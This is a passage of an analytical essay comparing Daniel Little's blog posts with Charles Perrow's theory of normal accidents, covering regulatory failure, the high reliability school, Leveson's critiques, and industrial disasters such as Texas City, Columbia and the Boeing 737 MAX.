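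### Comparing Perrow's two books

*Why do regulatory organizations fail?* (December 2019) contains Little's clearest comparison of *Normal Accidents* and *The Next Catastrophe*. He reuses parts of the 2012 post but asks how Perrow's pessimism about regulators relates to his theory of accidents. He concludes that they have little to do with each other. Complexity and tight coupling play "only incidental roles" in Perrow's account of regulatory failure, because an agency is neither complex nor tightly coupled in the way a petroleum plant is.

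FEMA failed after Katrina because of poor planning and coordination, incompetent leaders, and political direction from the White House. Little thinks these are fairly routine failures that could just as easily happen at a parcel company's headquarters. The NRC had too few staff for intensive inspections and depended too much on a few legislators, and its commissioners owed political favors.

Little says that Perrow instead explains failed regulation by "interests, influence, and power". An agency fails when its leaders have interests that conflict with safety, or when companies can influence its rules and how it enforces them. Little connects this explanation with Perrow's *Organizing America*, a history of how American corporations came to concentrate wealth and power. Perrow made the same connection in his 2012 essay, where he wrote that *The Next Catastrophe* expanded the theme of corporate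 consolidation.

The distinction is sound, and it affects what reform can achieve. A captured agency fails because influential people want something other than safety, so honest commissioners and more inspectors would help. But even the best regulator could not rule out a system accident.

The two books are more closely connected in what they say about the systems that agencies regulate. Perrow argues that breaking up the electricity industry would "uncouple the vulnerabilities" in the grid. In the 2012 essay he recommends building systems from separate modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others. Modules make interactions less complex and coupling looser. Decentralisation can therefore make a system accident less likely as well as less harmful, which Little's comparison leaves out.

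Little also suggests that somewhat tighter coupling might improve the NRC or the Environmental Protection Agency. He means a more direct connection between the scientists, engineers, inspectors and commissioners. It would help if an inspector's warning reached the commissioners sooner, but this is closer to good communication than to tight coupling in Perrow's sense. Perrow's term also implies less slack, and a regulator needs some slack to catch its own mistakes.

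Perrow had recommended much the same for homeland security in his 2006 article. He wanted a small White House office to give separate agencies clear direction and make them share information, and he opposed merging 22 agencies into one department. Little reports that Perrow preferred presidential to congressional control, but omits Perrow's reason, that such an office could coordinate the agencies without centralising them. Presidential control has its own dangers. Perrow also says that Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush each diverted FEMA to other purposes.

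### Who could demand better regulation

In 2012 Little ended by asking where the political demand for strong regulation would come from, and whether it would take a disaster to create that demand. In the 2019 post he considers the public, advocacy groups and the press.

He doesn't expect much from the public alone. People pay attention to only a few issues, for a limited time, and mostly those that affect the area where they live. Residents of Long Island fought hard against the Shoreham nuclear plant, but people in Chicago and Dallas did not join them. A company with profits at stake stays interested after the public has lost interest. Advocacy groups such as the Union of Concerned Scientists do better because they have money and national support and can keep working on an issue for years.

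Little is more confident about the press, and writes that reporting by the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* on how the Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 Max will "almost certainly" lead to improvements in aircraft safety. That reporting followed two fatal crashes, so it is better evidence that journalists can help correct a regulator after a disaster than that they can help prevent one.

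Stockton describes a more hopeful case. In 2007 both houses of Congress voted to stop the federal government from overriding stricter state rules on chemical plants. The industry and the Bush administration opposed the change, while environmental and worker safety groups campaigned for it. When Stockton wrote, the two houses had not yet agreed on a final text, but they had got that far without the electoral reform that Perrow thought necessary. Stockton attributes the result partly to the Democrats' victory in the 2006 elections. He also suspects that Senator Frank Lautenberg won votes by presenting the rules as a matter of national security. If so, the success owed something to an earlier disaster, because the attacks of 2001 had given that argument much of its force.

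## Little on whether accidents can be prevented, from 2019

Three weeks after asking why regulators fail, Little asked whether organisations can run dangerous technology safely. In *High reliability organizations*, from December 28, 2019, he calls Perrow's view "particularly negative" and contrasts it with two more hopeful views. Leveson deals with the same system accidents as Perrow but is more confident that better engineering and organisation can help. The other view comes from researchers who study high reliability organisations, which run hazardous technologies with very few serious failures.

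### The high reliability school

Little takes his summary of the school from *The Limits of Safety*, a book by the political scientist Scott Sagan. The school accepts that people make mistakes but believes that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". From a small number of studies, its researchers picked out features that reliable organisations appear to share:

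- Leaders put avoiding serious failures first and communicate this clearly and consistently.
- The organisation has several independent channels for communicating, deciding and acting, in case one fails.
- The people closest to a danger have the authority to respond to it.
- Managers recruit people who will maintain a culture of safety, and they keep up operations, vigilance and training without a break.
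- Staff learn from accidents and near misses, and use simulations to imagine new ones.

Little then turns to *Managing the Unexpected*, in which Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, offer managers five maxims:

1. **Pay attention to weak signals.** A refinery pump that keeps failing may be an early sign of something worse, and managers have to be willing to hear about it.
2. **Avoid extreme simplification.** NASA managers dismissed the foam that hit the space shuttle Columbia at launch because they classed it with many earlier debris strikes.
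3. **Pay close attention to operations.** Little's own example is Boeing, which moved its headquarters to Chicago, far from its engineers and factories in Seattle.
4. **Maintain a commitment to resilience.** A plant should be able to keep going after a mishap, so that a power cut, for example, does not also stop the cooling water.
5. **Defer to expertise.** Weick and Sutcliffe describe senior executives who overrode subordinates who knew more than they did.

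Little thinks one could rate an organisation on these maxims before it has a serious failure, and that the organisation could then improve. This would be useful, but the business failures that Weick and Sutcliffe describe, such as the collapse of the bank Washington Mutual in 2008, are limited evidence that the maxims work. They suggest that ignoring a maxim can do serious harm, but they don't show how often organisations that follow all five fail anyway.

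He also finds that the book gives little emphasis to several things other researchers consider important. These include a high priority for safety among top managers, a safety executive who has real power and is independent of production, redundancy, some decentralisation, good training and a culture of honesty. The first two matter most if, as Little says, safety unavoidably competes with cost and profit. An engineer who spots a weak signal achieves little by reporting it to a manager whose bonus depends on output. Redundancy is less of an omission, because Little's explanation of resilience includes avoiding designs in which a single failure stops everything.

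Little leaves open whether any arrangements consistently and significantly reduce accidents and the harm they do, or whether the high reliability organisation is "more chimera than reality". He calls this the "genuinely important question". Perrow could agree that such arrangements exist and keep his theory, since he grants that good training and backups prevent many accidents.

### The evidence on each side

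The school's evidence comes from organisations that had long worked safely. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini (1991) drew on studies of two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of an electricity grid, and firefighting teams. On a carrier, at least three people share control over setting the gear that stops a landing plane, and even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

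Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, complain that Perrow's followers and the high reliability school have mostly exchanged examples, with one side citing a plane crash and the other the falling number of crashes. Sagan's book, which compares the two theories, describes many near misses with nuclear weapons. A follower of Perrow can read these as lucky escapes, and a member of the high reliability school as proof that the defences worked.

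Leveson and colleagues also object that the school chose organisations for their good records and then looked at what they did. That method cannot show that the practices produced the records. Suppose 100 plants each have a 2 per cent chance of a major accident every year. About 82 will get through a decade without one, although all 100 are equally dangerous. Luck is a poor explanation for the safety record of air traffic control, which handles thousands of flights a day, but it could easily explain a clean record at a plant where the feared accident is very rare.

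A more damaging objection is that most of the systems the school studied were neither interactively complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the contact between them, and keeps planes far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. Perrow can use this objection because he had already noted that separation rules loosened the coupling in air traffic control. If these systems lack even one of his two properties, their safety is not evidence against his theory, which is about systems that have both.

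But the same argument counts against Perrow, since it means engineers can often choose how complex and tightly coupled a system will be. Leveson and colleagues say he wrongly treats all the systems in an industry as alike. American nuclear plants have similar designs largely for political reasons, and a different reactor need not have the same dangers. Perrow could reply that companies have a reason to choose the dangerous designs, since Leveson and colleagues themselves say that linear, loosely coupled systems are often less efficient. This is a fair reply about what companies will do, but it weakens his case for abandoning nuclear power as a whole.

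They also compare Perrow's chart with accident records. He classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners seldom crashed. Mining and manufacturing are lower on the chart, but mines, refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow has a good answer to most of this. His theory is about system accidents, not well-understood ones such as roof falls, which can kill many people in a mine. He also puts chemical plants next to nuclear plants on his chart, separately from most manufacturing, so he would expect accidents there.

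Perrow has a harder time answering the charge of circularity. He admitted in a footnote to *Normal Accidents* that he might have judged some systems complex and tightly coupled partly because he knew they had many system accidents. Measuring the two properties directly in particular designs would fix this, which is why the later study of chemical plants that he welcomed is important.

### Backups, authority and competing goals

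Leveson and colleagues largely agree with Perrow about redundancy. Challenger's booster joints had a second O-ring as a backup, but the failure of the first led the second to fail. The backup had also made managers more confident about launching in the cold. Leveson and colleagues think redundancy helps in loosely coupled systems, where it protects against random part failures, but does nothing about design mistakes.

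They disagree with Perrow because they think engineers have better methods that need not add complexity. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can wire them wrongly. Perrow could reply that engineers can only design out hazards they have recognised, and that his theory concerns the ones nobody has recognised. That objection holds for the connectors but not for decoupling, which they also list. If two parts cannot affect each other, it doesn't matter whether anyone foresaw how they might. Perrow recommends decoupling too, so the remaining disagreement is about how far engineers can decouple a system that still has to do its job.

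The school's example of giving authority to people close to the danger is the sailor who can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor can make only one decision, which almost always leads to a safe state because few other planes are nearby. A pilot who calls off a landing at a busy airport may come too close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway, and this had recently caused near misses. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such safe choice about the cooling water.

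Perrow claims that complexity and tight coupling require opposite kinds of organisation. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on military accidents, describes the school's answer that a flexible organisation can centralise authority in some situations and decentralise it in others, and that some naval units with complex technology have excellent safety records. Perrow could reply that people have to know what situation they are in before they can switch, and that people at Three Mile Island didn't know what situation they were in.

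The organisations in these studies also had unusual advantages. La Porte and Consolini wrote that their members understood the technology almost fully and that it changed little. Air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, partly because attempts to introduce new technology had failed. Few companies can keep their technology fixed for that long. *Machine Failing* reports that scholars have proposed the high reliability model for autonomous weapons, but these weapons are too new for anyone to have decades of experience with them.

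Safety was also the main purpose of several of these organisations, or at least did not conflict with their main purpose. A carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flights in bad weather without much loss, but in a war it may have to launch them. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the International Space Station, while its managers were saying that safety came first. This supports Little's complaint that Weick and Sutcliffe neglect the priorities of top managers, though it also suggests that stating the right priority is not enough.

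Leveson and colleagues argue that both sides wrongly assume that something must fail for an accident to happen. Lowering the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a brief false signal, which engineers had expected. The software treated the signal as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. As at the English chemical reactor, no part failed. Perrow could drop the word "failure" from his definition without changing his theory much, because he is concerned with interactions that nobody anticipated. The criticism is a bigger problem for the high reliability school, since a crew or component can do its job perfectly every time and still contribute to a disaster.

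High reliability organisations therefore exist, if the term just means organisations with very good records. There is much less evidence that a nuclear plant or a chemical company could get the same results by copying their practices.

### Four kinds of cause

Little returned to the causes of accidents in May 2023, in the Understanding Society post *Sources of technology failure*. He sorts them into four kinds and says that most or all four are often involved in the same disaster.

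| Kind of cause | What it includes | Little's examples |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Complex interactions, tight coupling, design flaws | Texas City refinery |
| Organisational dysfunctions | Cost-cutting, poor communication and training, weak safety culture | Deepwater Horizon oil rig |
| Behavioural shortcomings | Distracted supervisors, inspectors who take shortcuts, staff who hide near misses | Bhopal, Texas City refinery |
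| Regulatory shortcomings | Regulatory capture, too little money, weak powers of enforcement | Longford gas plant, Davis-Besse nuclear plant, East Palestine train derailment |

Little describes both of Perrow's properties under system failures. To explain complexity, he imagines a part A that affects B, C and D, while B and D also affect A, and a change in C makes D behave unexpectedly. An operator who sees a problem in A cannot easily tell whether it began there or came from B or D. Little also cites Hopkins's observation that the largest and most complex American refineries in one study were also the oldest. Their owners had added and modified processes over so many years that nobody understood the whole plant.

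Little's main example of a system failure is the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City. By his account, flammable liquid in a tall tower was not supposed to rise above ten feet, and the level gauge could not measure anything higher. Above that height the operators got only an alarm, which they routinely ignored. They could not tell that the liquid had reached 80 feet, and it kept rising until it overflowed and exploded. Little cites the final report of the Chemical Safety Board, the US agency that investigates such accidents.

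The gauge resembles the instruments at Three Mile Island, which also could not show operators the level they most needed to know. But Texas City is a poor example of a system accident in Perrow's sense, because somebody had foreseen that the tower might overfill, set a limit and installed an alarm. A taller gauge would have shown the operators what was happening, so the accident better fits the other part of Little's category, the design flaws that Leveson studies. Ignoring the alarm was a fault in how people worked, and Little also lists the refinery under behavioural shortcomings.

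Little's 2019 post describes complexity and coupling accurately but does not say that they make accidents inevitable, which is Perrow's most distinctive claim. The post treats them as one of four kinds of cause. Training, honest inspectors and stronger regulators are remedies for the other three, so a reader could easily conclude that complexity is one more defect to fix, whereas Perrow meant it as a limit on what all the remedies can achieve.

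In return, Little can use Perrow's ideas to explain disasters that Perrow would not call normal accidents, including most of the famous ones. With four kinds of cause, he can say that bad management and a dangerous design made each other worse. At Texas City, a gauge showed the wrong level and the operators ignored an alarm, and each failure would have mattered less without the other.

### Executives who study disasters

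Little ends the post by imagining an "alternative universe" in which everyone from chief executives to staff in risky businesses has read four to six detailed studies of major accidents. He suggests studies of Longford, Texas City, Columbia, the Boeing 737 MAX, Deepwater Horizon and Davis-Besse. He thinks these readers would be much better prepared to prevent similar failures, and that the world would be safer.

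He had written about some of these cases before. In a post on the 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, on his blog Understanding Society, Little recommends Hopkins's books as "crucial reading". He treats the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened within five months of each other, as an organisational and regulatory failure, and describes enormous pressure on Boeing to work fast and cut costs. In 2023 he adds that the Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing's own experts assess critical safety features.

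His proposal assumes that disasters are similar enough for people to learn from them, which is plausible for organisational causes. Little finds relentless cost-cutting and a weak commitment to safety in many of the studies. He also says executives who call safety their top priority often track only the working days lost to injuries. That figure reflects injuries such as falls and cuts, which can be very rare at a plant even when a tower is close to overflowing. An executive who had read about Texas City might ask for better measures.

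Reading case studies would help less with a system accident, because the next one will involve a combination of failures that is not in them. It could still teach executives to distrust a reassuring instrument or to pay for more slack. A bigger problem is that executives who understand the danger may still cut costs if they expect to profit and the public bears much of the loss. Little's section on regulation implies that education is not enough, since he says that risky industries plainly need regulators.

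### Little's later posts of 2023

Two months later, in *The air traffic control system and ethno-cognition* (2023), Little reviewed *Dead Reckoning*, a study of air traffic control by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2023) calls air traffic control her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right, after three books about how things go wrong in organisations. She finds that safety depends on the controllers, who learn through long experience to interpret changing conditions in the sky, a skill that no rulebook fully describes. She warns that cutting their numbers would make collisions more likely.

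Leveson and colleagues credit the design of the same system, but the two explanations are compatible. The distance between planes gives controllers time to correct a mistake, and their skill lets them use it. An organisation that copied the training without allowing that time could not expect the same safety record.

Little mentions Perrow again in *Regulatory failure in freight rail traffic* (July 22, 2023), this time quoting his claim that almost every major industrial accident in recent times involved regulatory failure or deregulation. The post also contains a good example of coupling, though Little does not connect it with Perrow. Railway companies save money by tightening schedules, which links the network more closely, so a disruption in St. Louis can cause congestion in Pittsburgh. A business decision creates this coupling, and a regulator could in principle require the companies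 to restore some slack.

In August Little returned to whether organisations can make themselves safer, without mentioning Perrow. In *Are organizations emergent?* (2023), he imagines two chemical plants, Alpha and Beta, that make similar products by similar processes. Alpha's owners have cut staff and neglected training, and its supervisors don't believe executives would want them to stop production to check a strange temperature reading. Beta's owners have paid for staff, training and maintenance, and its supervisors believe executives would want them to stop. These differences last for decades while workers come and go, and Alpha has more accidents.

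The plants are invented, so they illustrate Little's view but are not evidence for it. He says, though, that the same features appear in studies of the 737 MAX, Deepwater Horizon and Texas City. If he is right, good organisation makes a lasting difference to the accident rate, which is close to a hopeful answer to his 2019 question. But Beta has gone only ten years without a major fire, and its process is about as complex as Alpha's, so Perrow could still expect a system accident at either plant.

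Little is more cautious in *Mistakes by organizations* (December 2023), which was still the newest post under the blog's heading *safety and technology failure* in February 2026. He argues that an organisation can blunder even when each of its units acts sensibly, because the units have different information and priorities and no single mind directs them. Ford's top executive never intended to sell an unsafe car, but loosely connected decisions across the company produced the Pinto. Telling people to be more careful is therefore useless. Little recommends making organisations "disaster-resistant" through measures such as redundancy and better training, but says their loose links "pose permanent risks".

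Perrow also thought that some risk was permanent, but he attributed it to machinery whose parts are linked too tightly for anyone to intervene. Little worries instead that people's work is too loosely connected for anyone to coordinate. A company can have both problems, and linking its departments more closely would not loosen the links between the parts of its machinery.
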